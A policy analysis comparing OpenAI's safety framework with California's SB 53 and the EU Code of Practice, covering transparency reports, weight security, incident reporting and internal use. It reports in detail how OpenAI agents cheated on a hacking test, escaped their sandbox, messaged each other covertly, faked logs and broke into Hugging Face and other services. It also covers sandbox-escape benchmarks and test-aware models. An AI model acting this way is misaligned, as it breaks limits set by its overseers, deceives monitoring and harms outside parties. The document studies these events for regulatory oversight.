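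The AI Office does not have to approve the report before a release. If the Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can submit the full report up to 15 business days late. It must first submit an interim version that gives its reasons for going ahead with the release and describes any developments that change the wider risk landscape.

The Code requires signatories to publish a summary with high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, but only where necessary, as with frameworks. A signatory need not publish a summary for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, a model it has already assessed. SB 53 has no such exception for a new frontier model.

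In the FGF, OpenAI says it documents its results in a Model Report, which it equates with California's transparency report, and also publishes details in system cards. The two reports can't be quite the same, because the transparency report must be public and OpenAI does not promise to publish the full Model Report. In practice, the system card probably serves as the transparency report, which SB 53 expressly allows.

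### The GPT-6 Astra card against SB 53

OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra system card on September 3, 2026. Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* reports that the release began the same day, so the card was on time. The first users were enterprise customers with access to Daybreak, OpenAI's program for vetted cyber defenders, according to the same article. The table checks the card's main text, without the appendices, against the eleven items in SB 53.

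| SB 53 item | Main text of the card |
|---|---|
| Developer's website | Met: the card is on OpenAI's site |
| A way to contact the developer | No entry |
| Release date | September 3, 2026 |
| Supported languages | No list |
| Kinds of output | No explicit list, though the tests cover text and actions taken with tools |
| Intended uses | Scattered through the card, including coding, office work and cyber defense |
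| General restrictions on use | Described at length |
| Assessments of catastrophic risk | Cyber, biological and chemical risk, self-improvement, and tests of alignment and monitoring |
| Results | Reported in detail |
| Involvement of third parties | Reported in detail |
| Other steps under the framework | Safeguards, internal review and leadership's decision, all under the PF |

The card covers the hard items better than the easy ones. The languages, kinds of output and contact details would take only a few lines to add, and OpenAI may already give them in an appendix or elsewhere on its website. But SB 53 requires them to appear in the report itself or in a larger document that includes it, so details on separate web pages may not be enough.

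The Next Web (2026) reported that Astra refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a software flaw can be exploited. According to the card, OpenAI found that the model completed 2.4% of requests for such exploits with standard safeguards, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, the more permissive setting for approved defenders.

SB 53 requires OpenAI to disclose only the "extent" of third-party involvement, but OpenAI also published limits of that testing that weaken its own case. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra. It found that Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested, and concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. The UK's AI Security Institute could not complete its tests of how well people can monitor Astra during longer tasks with tools.

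SB 53 calls for assessments conducted under the developer's official framework, which is the FGF, but the card's main text uses the PF's levels and doesn't mention the FGF. This is probably not a serious defect, since the tests cover much the same dangers.

OpenAI withheld the names of the browser and operating system that Astra broke into, and the details of the attacks, because other systems might still have the same flaws. This fits SB 53's requirement that developers describe and justify their redactions. The card also gives only a public summary of OpenAI's internal Safeguards Report.

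The card has a dated change log. On September 22, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests, which it had run with an incorrect setting, and added an appendix on two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The Code requires a change log when a signatory updates a Model Report, but SB 53 doesn't require one for a transparency report.

### When OpenAI must update a Model Report

Under the Code, a signatory must update a Model Report when it has reason to believe that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with three exceptions. The FGF follows this structure but is less strict in several places.

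| | Code of Practice | FGF |
|---|---|---|
| Every six months | Provide an updated report | "Determine whether to update" the report |
| Exception for an unchanged model | Capabilities, propensities "and/or" affordances have not changed | Capabilities have not "materially" changed |
| Exception for a successor | The signatory will release a more capable model in less than a month | OpenAI plans to do so |
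| Exception for a similarly safe model | Must hold for each identified systemic risk | Does not mention each risk |
| Incidents given as grounds for an update | Serious incidents and near misses, including those of similar models | A serious incident |
| Deliberate changes to a model | Finish the update before releasing the change | No deadline |

A *capability* is something a model can do. A *propensity* is something it tends to do, such as deceiving users or ignoring limits. An *affordance* is something its setup allows, such as access to tools, more computing power or less human oversight.

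A model's capability and its propensity to break rules can change independently. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and planted a tempting shortcut, a separate system they were not supposed to attack. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden system 55.4% of the time. Astra never did, although it is the better hacker. Further training could also make a model more likely to break such a rule.

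The FGF's exception could cover that kind of change. If OpenAI retrained a model to be more persistent, the model might start working around security warnings while scoring the same on every capability test. The changed propensity should rule out the exception under the Code, but the FGF would let OpenAI decide at the six-month review that no update was necessary.

A model's affordances can change without retraining. On September 29, OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra and use its existing capabilities. An agent that runs continuously has more opportunities to cause harm than a chatbot that only responds to questions, even if both use the same model. OpenAI reported this change publicly, but under the exception in the FGF it would not have had to update the Model Report.

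Another part of the FGF reduces the gap. OpenAI promises to update a report if new uses or integrations "materially increase risk", and it gives this only as an example of when an update might be needed, so a dangerous change in affordances or propensities could also lead to one. But OpenAI would first have to conclude that the change had undermined its case for accepting the risk, whereas the six-month rule is meant to catch changes that nobody has recognized as dangerous.

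Because of the Code's phrase "and/or", a signatory could argue that unchanged capabilities are enough for the exception, even if propensities and affordances have changed. This reading seems weak, since Samwald and colleagues say that signatories should interpret every measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. It also would not explain why OpenAI added the word "materially".

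The phrase "determine whether to update" may give OpenAI less discretion than it appears to. OpenAI lists when it will not consider an update necessary, so it may intend to update in all other cases. The confidential framework may also follow the Code more closely, and OpenAI can't change its duties under the Code by paraphrasing them.

The six-month rule has also had little chance to apply so far, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra and a new model normally needs its own report. The rule would matter more if releases slowed or if an older model remained among OpenAI's most capable for six months.

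SB 53 also requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer determines that a model is "substantially modified" enough to need a new transparency report. The FGF has no test for this, and its main rule on updates applies only to models "subject to the EU AI Act". The closest it comes is the example of capabilities that materially change through further training. OpenAI could argue that this describes its approach, but a reader could not use it to predict which modified models will get a new report in California.

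### Lighter-touch evaluations

The Code requires signatories to run quicker tests between full assessments, which they can automate. These "lighter-touch" evaluations do not have to meet the Code's standards for rigor, staffing or outside testing. If the results are worrying, signatories must look more closely or carry out a full assessment.

Signatories must run these tests throughout a model's life at "trigger points", which their full framework must describe and justify. A trigger can depend on time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the computing power a model uses to answer, or affordances. For example, a developer could test a model each time its training compute doubles, or before giving it access to a new tool.

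In the FGF, OpenAI says it "may from time to time" run such tests, for example when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed. The second trigger is a poor substitute for a fixed schedule, because routine tests are most valuable when nobody yet suspects a problem. The word "may" also means that OpenAI could skip the tests without departing from the framework.

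OpenAI's practice seems stricter than the FGF. The Astra card describes alignment tests that can block a model from internal use, which amounts to a trigger at a fixed stage of development. OpenAI could have described the same kind of trigger in the FGF.

### How OpenAI protects the weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model without OpenAI's monitoring or account bans, and can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Most of the safeguards OpenAI relies on when it accepts a risk would therefore fail after a theft.

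Both SB 53 and the Code refer to "unreleased" weights or parameters, meaning those the developer has not published, even if the model is available through ChatGPT. Under the Code, the developer must protect the weights until it publishes or securely deletes them. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, since stealing it would give an attacker little.

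OpenAI groups its protections under four headings, and the appendix by Samwald and colleagues covers the same ground in more detail.

| Area | FGF | Further detail in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | Encryption in storage and in transit, monitoring, multi-factor login, approval by several people, logs, guarded buildings | A register of every copy, alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, protection while the weights are in use |
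| Access through software | Authorized staff only, regular reviews, rate limits, monitoring | Access reviews at least every six months, security review of the software |
| Insiders | Staff screening and training, monitoring for unusual activity, sandboxed models with restricted outbound connections | Checks for tampering with training data |
| Assurance | Simulated attacks, vulnerability scans, outside audits, round-the-clock incident response | Bug bounties, tests of staff integrity |

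Several of these controls make theft slower or require accomplices. With multi-party approval, a thief who bribes one employee still needs the help of another. A rate limit restricts how fast data can leave through an interface. If a model's weights took up 2 terabytes, copying them would take about half an hour at 1 gigabyte per second but 23 days at 1 megabyte per second, which would give security staff much longer to notice.

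Encrypting the weights in storage and in transit does not protect them while the model runs, because a computer normally has to decrypt them first. To address this, the Code calls for "confidential computing" where appropriate, which uses special hardware to protect data during use. The FGF does not mention confidential computing, but OpenAI calls its list of security measures "non-exhaustive", so the company may use it anyway.

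The Code counts AI models as possible insiders, since a model might try to copy its own weights or sabotage training. A sandbox is meant to prevent this by isolating the model from other systems, and restricting outbound connections makes it harder to send anything out. Neither measure is guaranteed to work, and in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment.

OpenAI has since measured how well its models can attack this kind of barrier. In Sandbox Bench, models try to break 22 pieces of software inspired by those in OpenAI's internal systems. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded once and Astra ten times, including against one of the three programs that filter outbound traffic. OpenAI says its security does not depend on these programs alone, because further layers such as hardened virtual machines surround them. That design is reasonable, but the jump from one success to ten shows how quickly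 a layer can become ineffective.

OpenAI also tightened security around Astra itself, with encryption and stronger access controls for its checkpoints. It is unclear what was new about the encryption, because OpenAI had already said in May that it encrypted model weights. It may have introduced stronger encryption, or extended encryption to checkpoints that had lacked it. If some checkpoints were unencrypted before, the FGF's description was too broad.

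### What the audits establish

OpenAI says its security program is "aligned with" four international standards: ISO 27001, 27017, 27018 and 27701. It claims certification only for ISO 27001, which covers how an organization manages information security risks. ISO 27017 deals with cloud services. ISO 27018 and 27701 mainly deal with protecting personal data, so they have little to do with preventing the theft of model weights.

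OpenAI also undergoes SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an independent accountant examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. They are useful evidence that staff follow the rules. For example, if OpenAI requires two people to approve access to weights, an auditor can check a sample of requests for both approvals.

But the auditor would not learn from this whether a skilled attacker could bypass the approval system through an unknown software flaw. The FGF also doesn't specify whether the audits cover the computers that hold unreleased weights. Simulated attacks test more directly whether weights could be stolen. OpenAI says it carries them out, but the FGF doesn't include any results.

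### The missing attackers

Measure 6.1 of the Code requires signatories to set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers they intend to withstand. These must include insiders and "non-state external threats", which Samwald and colleagues define as a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. The group starts with major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the target.

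The Code does not expressly list foreign intelligence services, which can spend far more than the actors it does list. But a signatory must also include "other expected threat actors" and consider its models' current and expected capabilities. A signatory whose model can break into well-protected systems without human help would find it hard to argue that no government would want the weights.

The public FGF contains no such goal. OpenAI includes a heading for insider threats but does not describe the insiders it plans for, and it names no outside attackers. It says its protections serve "the goals described above", but those are the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its assets, which almost any company could adopt as goals. The security section of the Astra card doesn't name any attackers either.

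OpenAI may have met Measure 6.1 in private, since every Model Report must contain the Security Goal and explain how the protections achieve it. Security is a good reason to keep network designs out of the public summary, but a much weaker reason to leave out the type of attacker the protections are meant to stop. If OpenAI said it aimed to stop a well-funded criminal group but could not yet promise to stop a foreign intelligence service, the public would learn a lot about the remaining risk, while such a service would probably learn very little.

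SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it protects unreleased weights against unauthorized changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders, but it has no equivalent of the Security Goal. OpenAI's list of controls appears to meet the requirement. In California, the list may matter more than a goal would, because OpenAI has to comply with what it published. Someone outside the company would struggle to prove that OpenAI's security was inadequate, but an investigator could check whether it runs its models in sandboxes with outbound connections restricted by default.

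## Which incidents must be reported, tested on the Hugging Face breach

California and the EU both require OpenAI to report certain incidents to a government office, but they differ widely on which ones. If a spy stole the weights of an unreleased model and nobody was physically harmed, OpenAI would have to report the theft within five days under the Code of Practice, but would probably not have to report it under SB 53.

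In July 2026, about six weeks after the FGF was published, OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The breach was an early test of SB 53, the EU Code of Practice and OpenAI's own process.

### How OpenAI handles an incident

In the FGF, OpenAI describes a process with five stages:

1. OpenAI detects a possible incident through automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators, the press, or a review of activity on or off its platform.
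2. Staff decide whether it is an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify.
3. Response teams contain the incident and investigate its cause, scope and impact.
4. OpenAI makes longer-term repairs, and "may" write a retrospective.
5. OpenAI checks whether any law requires a report, or whether it should contact someone outside for another reason, such as a voluntary commitment.

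The detailed rules are in an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which the FGF mentions but does not reproduce. The FGF also omits a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents. Readers can't tell what counts as severe, who decides to file a report, or how long each stage may take. The FGF probably still satisfies SB 53, which asks only for a description of the developer's approach. But California has little to hold OpenAI to, because nearly every rule that staff could break is in a private document.

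The order of the stages could also make OpenAI's first report late. OpenAI says it will gather information for its reports "from the investigation and remediation phase", but a full investigation can take much longer than the law allows for a first report. In the Hugging Face case, more than five weeks passed between the first alert and OpenAI's full technical report. However, OpenAI promises to meet the required deadlines, so it presumably files a preliminary report when it has to.

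### What each law requires

| Rules | Trigger | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Unauthorized access to, changes to or theft of a frontier model's weights, resulting in death or bodily injury | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | 15 days |
| SB 53 | A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | 15 days |
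| SB 53 | Any of these four, if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Code of Practice | A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Code of Practice | A person's death | 10 days |
| Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

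(The fourth SB 53 trigger has an exception for some evaluations.)

California's reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident, while the Code's begins when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. Under the Code, a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report.

Suppose an OpenAI model escapes the company's control and attacks a hospital's computers, and a patient dies because treatment is delayed. OpenAI would have 15 days to report the incident to California. In the EU, it would have five days to report the cyberattack and ten to report the death. If the hospital switched to paper records and nobody was harmed, the EU's five-day rule could still apply, but the two California triggers that require death or injury would not.

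SB 53 requires a report to include only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report later. The Code requires more, including the chain of events and the signatory's response. The signatory must also update its report on an unresolved incident at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

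Reports under SB 53 go to California's Office of Emergency Services, while the 24-hour notice goes to an authority appropriate to the incident, such as the police. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, members of the public can also report incidents to the office. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Starting January 1, 2027, the office will publish information once a year, but only in anonymized, combined form, so Californians may never learn whether a company reported a particular incident.

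### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a very difficult test of how well its models can exploit software flaws. It had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and had isolated them from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model built only for internal use carried out most of the activity in the incident. Many copies of it worked at once as separate agents.

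| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During a training run, an agent leaves a message for other agents, using a channel OpenAI had not provided |
| May 26 | An agent gains internet access that OpenAI had not allowed; an internal team notices such activity in late May |
| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity causes an outage in an internal service, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| July 8 | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, but agents regain internet access |
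| July 9 | An agent takes over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform |
| July 11–12 | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers and widen their access |
| July 13–19 | Agents work their way to administrator access on one of OpenAI's own research clusters |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
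| July 21 | OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

The agents were looking for the answers to the test. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 of them found the improvised message board and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They obtained some private data and credentials for Hugging Face's internal systems. OpenAI (2026) also found that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident.

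The episode exposed a weakness in the second stage of OpenAI's process. A team had seen warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. They fixed the security holes they knew of and let the tests resume. OpenAI's separate plans for AI safety and cybersecurity may have made this mistake easier, since staff could treat the outage as an ordinary security problem without asking what the models were doing.

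OpenAI has since said it is strengthening its response plan with clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A rule that specific would be useful in the FGF because outsiders could later check whether staff had followed it.

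### Did SB 53 require a report?

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gave two reasons why SB 53 did not apply to the Hugging Face breach. KQED wrote that the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local also described the law as limited to incidents outside an evaluation.

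Both reasons are too broad. SB 53 makes an exception for evaluations only in its fourth trigger, which covers a model deceiving its developer, and only if the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior". The exception would not cover a model that escaped during a safety test and injured someone. The fourth trigger also doesn't require any death, injury or damage.

The first three triggers are easy to rule out:

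- **Weights.** No public account describes an injury, so even a theft of weights would not have counted.
- **Catastrophic risk.** A cyberattack without human oversight and an escape from the developer's control are both on the statute's list of dangerous conduct. But the known harm is far below 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.
- **Loss of control.** OpenAI did lose control of its models, but nobody is known to have died or suffered an injury.

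The fourth trigger is much closer, and it depends on three questions.

#### Was the test designed to elicit this behavior?

The exception probably doesn't cover ExploitGym. "This behavior" most naturally means using deception against the developer to get around its controls, while ExploitGym measures whether a model can attack software. The exception seems to describe tests like the one in which OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to sabotage a simulated version of OpenAI's own systems.

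OpenAI had deliberately cut off internet access, and it later described the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Both facts weaken an argument OpenAI could make, that a hacking test invites a model to attack any barrier it meets, including the ones that contain the test. That argument also wouldn't cover the training runs in May, when the agents began sending each other messages and reaching the internet, because those runs were not evaluations.

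#### Did the models deceive OpenAI?

It is less certain that the agents were deceptive. Mission Local, citing an independent report by the research nonprofit METR, says that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log looks like deception aimed at monitoring. The messages are weaker evidence, because the agents may have wanted to share information without caring whether OpenAI noticed. Breaking through a barrier isn't necessarily deceptive either, because it can be done openly.

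OpenAI's own analysis suggests that the incident was not a case of deception. It attributes the incident to four patterns: cheating to earn a higher score, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. None of these is an attempt to mislead OpenAI, although cheating and hidden communication can easily involve deception.

#### Did the incident show materially increased catastrophic risk?

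OpenAI called the breach "a warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". If agents can break into a well-run technology company to cheat on a test, a much more damaging attack becomes easier to imagine. But these agents had a narrow aim and took limited data, and OpenAI deactivated the main model afterward. SB 53 does not set a baseline for measuring an increase in risk, so a court would have to choose one.

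California says OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face breach. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The office later added that SB 53 is not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

That conclusion is defensible, because a report was due only if the models' conduct was deceptive and showed materially increased risk. But the evaluation exception is a poor basis for it. If other developers adopted KQED's reading, they might stop reporting anything that happens during a test, including incidents the law clearly covers.

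If the fourth trigger did apply, the deadline would be hard to calculate because it runs from "discovering" the incident, a term SB 53 does not define. If OpenAI discovered the incident on July 20, when it connected its models to the breach, the deadline was August 4. But the internal team saw some of the unauthorized activity in late May. If that activity already amounted to a critical safety incident, and if one team's knowledge counts as the company's, the deadline passed in June.

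Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. In August, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, had asked California to strengthen SB 53.

### The European five-day rule

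The breach fits the Code's second trigger, which explicitly covers cyberattacks and does not require an injury, much better than anything in SB 53. The seriousness of the breach would be hard to dispute, because the agents gained administrator-level access on several groups of Hugging Face's servers and OpenAI itself called the result a "platform-level compromise".

The other European triggers fit less well. Nobody is known to have died, and there is no sign of irreversible damage to critical infrastructure. If the private data included personal information, the incident might also have broken EU data protection law, but the deadline for reporting that is 15 days, so the five-day deadline would still come first.

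*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) examines the AI Act's own definition of a serious incident, which covers death and serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not list cybersecurity breaches, so OpenAI could argue that a breach is reportable only if it also causes one of these harms.

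This argument is stronger under the Act than under the Code. OpenAI signed the Code, which sets a deadline specifically for cyberattacks. If a cyberattack counted only when it caused some other listed harm, that separate deadline would do little except make reports due sooner in a few cases. Even under the Act, breaking into many of a company's servers could perhaps count as serious harm to property, though this is far from settled.

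If OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on July 20, it had until July 25 to send the AI Office a first report. OpenAI says its own monitoring raised the alert. But according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. Even if OpenAI had known on July 16, the day Hugging Face publicly disclosed the breach, a report on the day of OpenAI's own announcement would have met the deadline.

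The earlier events matter under the Code too. Hennis notes that the Code refers three times to "near misses", a term the AI Act never uses. Signatories don't have to report near misses, but they must consider them when identifying risks, and a near miss can require them to reassess their whole framework. The unauthorized internet access in May looks like a near miss, since it could have led to a breach of an outside company and later did.

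### A model that was never for sale

The European rules may not apply to the internal model at all. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the case raises doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from testing, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach.

The argument against coverage is quite strong. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. OpenAI describes the main model as an "internal-only research prototype" that it never intended to release, which fits the exclusion closely.

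The best argument that the Code covers the breach is that GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. In its July announcement, OpenAI distinguishes Sol from the "pre-release" model, which suggests that Sol had already been released. Agents running on Sol reproduced one of the attacks and copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. If Sol was on the EU market, the research exclusion does not obviously help OpenAI, because the Code covers breaches to which a signatory's model contributed even indirectly.

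OpenAI could reply that Sol's share of the attack was small. If the AI Office looked only at what Sol did, it would have to decide whether copying some test data was a "serious" breach by itself. OpenAI could also reply that the Sol agents in the test had weaker safeguards than the version it sells, but that seems unconvincing because the Code also requires signatories to assess versions with fewer safeguards.

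Signatories to the Code also agree to report serious incidents throughout a model's life, which supports a wider reading. But a voluntary code that explains the Act probably can't extend it to models the Act leaves out. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a good case for not reporting the attack, even though the victim would have suffered almost the same harm.

Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, likewise concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Whether the AI Office learns of an incident with a new model could depend on whether an older model was also involved. This is odd for a reporting rule, because a developer's newest and least tested models are often the most likely to behave unexpectedly.

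### Whom OpenAI told

OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public within about two days of the July 19 alert. KQED reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had also communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. The report does not name the authorities.

OpenAI also told the AI Office, Herbosch writes, but that does not establish whether it met the five-day deadline, or whether it filed a formal report or gave notice in some other way. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the information requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter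 #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning both companies about safety incidents.

OpenAI's handling of two other incidents makes it hard to predict what it will report in Europe. In the spring, its agents took over a dormant German wiki. OpenAI filed a serious incident report, as the Commission confirmed on September 7, although Hennis doubts that the law required one. The company filed no formal report on the other incident, known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with OpenAI.

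A company may reasonably report more than it has to, and the Code encourages this by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But outsiders can't easily tell why a neglected wiki merited a formal report and RubyGems did not, and the FGF gives no criteria that would explain it.

The public record doesn't show whether OpenAI told California's Office of Emergency Services anything. Snow's statement means only that the office thought no report was due, and any report OpenAI filed would be confidential.

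The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, got some information by other means. He opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 29 (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the lawsuit accuses the company of withholding details of "the full universe of incidents" it knew about. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

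The complaint also states that OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It is unclear how serious most of these incidents were, and many may have been trivial. If none involved an injury, catastrophic harm or the kind of deception covered by the fourth trigger, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of them.

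## Models still in training or used only inside OpenAI

OpenAI's staff use new models before the public can. The models write code, run experiments and help build their successors. Lehane wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (September 2026) that AI agents could already do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days.

The FGF's most detailed checks come just before release, so a dangerous model could do harm before then. It could attack outside computers, as OpenAI's models did in the Hugging Face breach. It could also sabotage its own research, for example by hiding a flaw in the code that trains the next model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, counts the full automation of AI research among the problems that California still has to address after SB 53.

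### Internal use in the FGF and SB 53

OpenAI applies the FGF's risk process to released models. It also applies the process "in some cases", which it does not specify, to models used only inside the company. For these internal models, the process covers the risk that a model gets around oversight.

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from the internal use of its frontier models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The FGF's process is narrower because circumvention is the only internal risk it covers.

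Suppose a malicious employee asks an internal model, running without the filters applied to customers, to help design a biological weapon. If the model complies, it is following instructions and not circumventing anything. SB 53 covers this risk, but the FGF's scope sentence leaves it out. OpenAI's staff screening and monitoring for unusual activity might still catch the employee, but they would not measure how much help the model could give.

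Other passages in the FGF suggest wider coverage. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes harm from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. OpenAI also writes that a model with acceptable risk may be approved for "continued development and internal use (where applicable)", which implies that somebody reviews internal use. But if the risk is too high, OpenAI promises not to deploy the model, without promising to stop training it or to take it away from staff. OpenAI says only that risk assessment "may" take place during development.

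SB 53 also requires a developer to describe how it reviews its assessments and safeguards before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company. The FGF does not explain when internal use becomes extensive, or whether that decision gets its own review. Since the statute requires only a description of the developer's approach, a court might accept even this thin one. Still, the FGF probably matches SB 53 least well on internal use.

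The Preparedness Framework is stricter here, because some of its safeguards apply before large-scale internal use or even during development. However, it isn't OpenAI's framework under SB 53.

### The quarterly summaries

SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they give the office in writing. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

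The FGF doesn't mention the summaries. It doesn't have to, because the duty to send them is separate from the duty to publish a framework. But the public can't tell which schedule OpenAI follows, or whether it has sent any summaries.

The summaries fit the "trust but verify" approach that Ziosi describes, in which companies design their own safety practices and the government gets evidence to check them. The amount of evidence depends on the developer, because the statute requires a summary of "any" assessment. A developer that assessed nothing in a quarter would have nothing to summarize, though it might be departing from its own framework.

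One model can also replace another within a single three-month reporting period. GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra in less than three months.

If OpenAI followed the default schedule from January 1, 2026, it owed the state a summary around July 1. Its agents had gained unauthorized internet access in late May, and they broke into Hugging Face on July 11. If the summary had described the May activity, the state could have had about ten days' warning before the break-in. But OpenAI had to include that activity only if it was part of an assessment of catastrophic risk.

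### A model halfway through training

Suppose OpenAI is training a model and plans to use 3 × 10^26 operations in total. The model has learned to predict text and is halfway through reinforcement learning (RL), in which software rewards it for good results on tasks. No employee uses it for work yet, but it is already writing and running code in thousands of practice tasks.

| Stage | FGF | SB 53 | Code of Practice |
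|---|---|---|---|
| In training, not yet given to staff | Security controls; a risk assessment "may" take place | Security for unreleased weights; incident reports; unclear whether training counts as "internal use" | Quick tests at set trigger points, if the model is bound for the EU market |
| In use by staff | Risk process "in some cases", for circumvention of oversight | Management of all catastrophic risk from internal use; summaries to the state | As above |
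| About to be released | Full risk process | Review of assessments and safeguards; transparency report | Full assessment and Model Report |

The FGF's scope sentence does not reach this model, because OpenAI has not deployed it to anyone. The company's general security controls do apply.

SB 53 does not define "internal use", so it is unclear whether the term includes training. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk lists development and use separately, which suggests that legislators saw them as different things. If so, neither the internal-use topic nor the quarterly summaries cover a model until staff start working with it. One could argue that a model solving tasks on a company's computers is in use, whatever the purpose, but the first reading seems better.

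The model passed the EU's compute threshold after about 3% of its planned training, but California's only after a third. Until then, it may not have counted as a "frontier model" in California, even though OpenAI intended to make it one.

The Code of Practice covers the whole model lifecycle, including development before release. Article 52 of the AI Act also requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold. So if OpenAI plans to sell the model in Europe, it has duties there during training, although the full assessment is due only before release.

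A research prototype in mid-training falls outside the FGF's risk process and probably outside California's rules on internal use. If OpenAI never intends to sell the model, it is probably outside the European rules as well, because the AI Act excludes research models. California would still require OpenAI to protect the weights and report critical safety incidents once the model was large enough. The main model in the Hugging Face breach was also an internal research prototype.

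A developer could also treat a model as a prototype throughout training and then decide to sell it. The European assessment would then come after the model had already been running code for months.

### The pause in August

OpenAI considerably tightened its controls on unreleased models after July. Its public statements range from rules already in force to proposals for the whole industry.

| Date in 2026 | Subject | Status |
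|---|---|---|
| August 18 | Monitoring and stronger isolation during training and testing | Company rules, partly still being put in place at the time |
| August | A duty in SB 53 to monitor models during training and evaluation | Request to California |
| September 9 | Alignment tests before wider internal use of Astra | Company rule for one model |
| September 28 | Safety cases for training runs | Guidelines that OpenAI was starting to apply |
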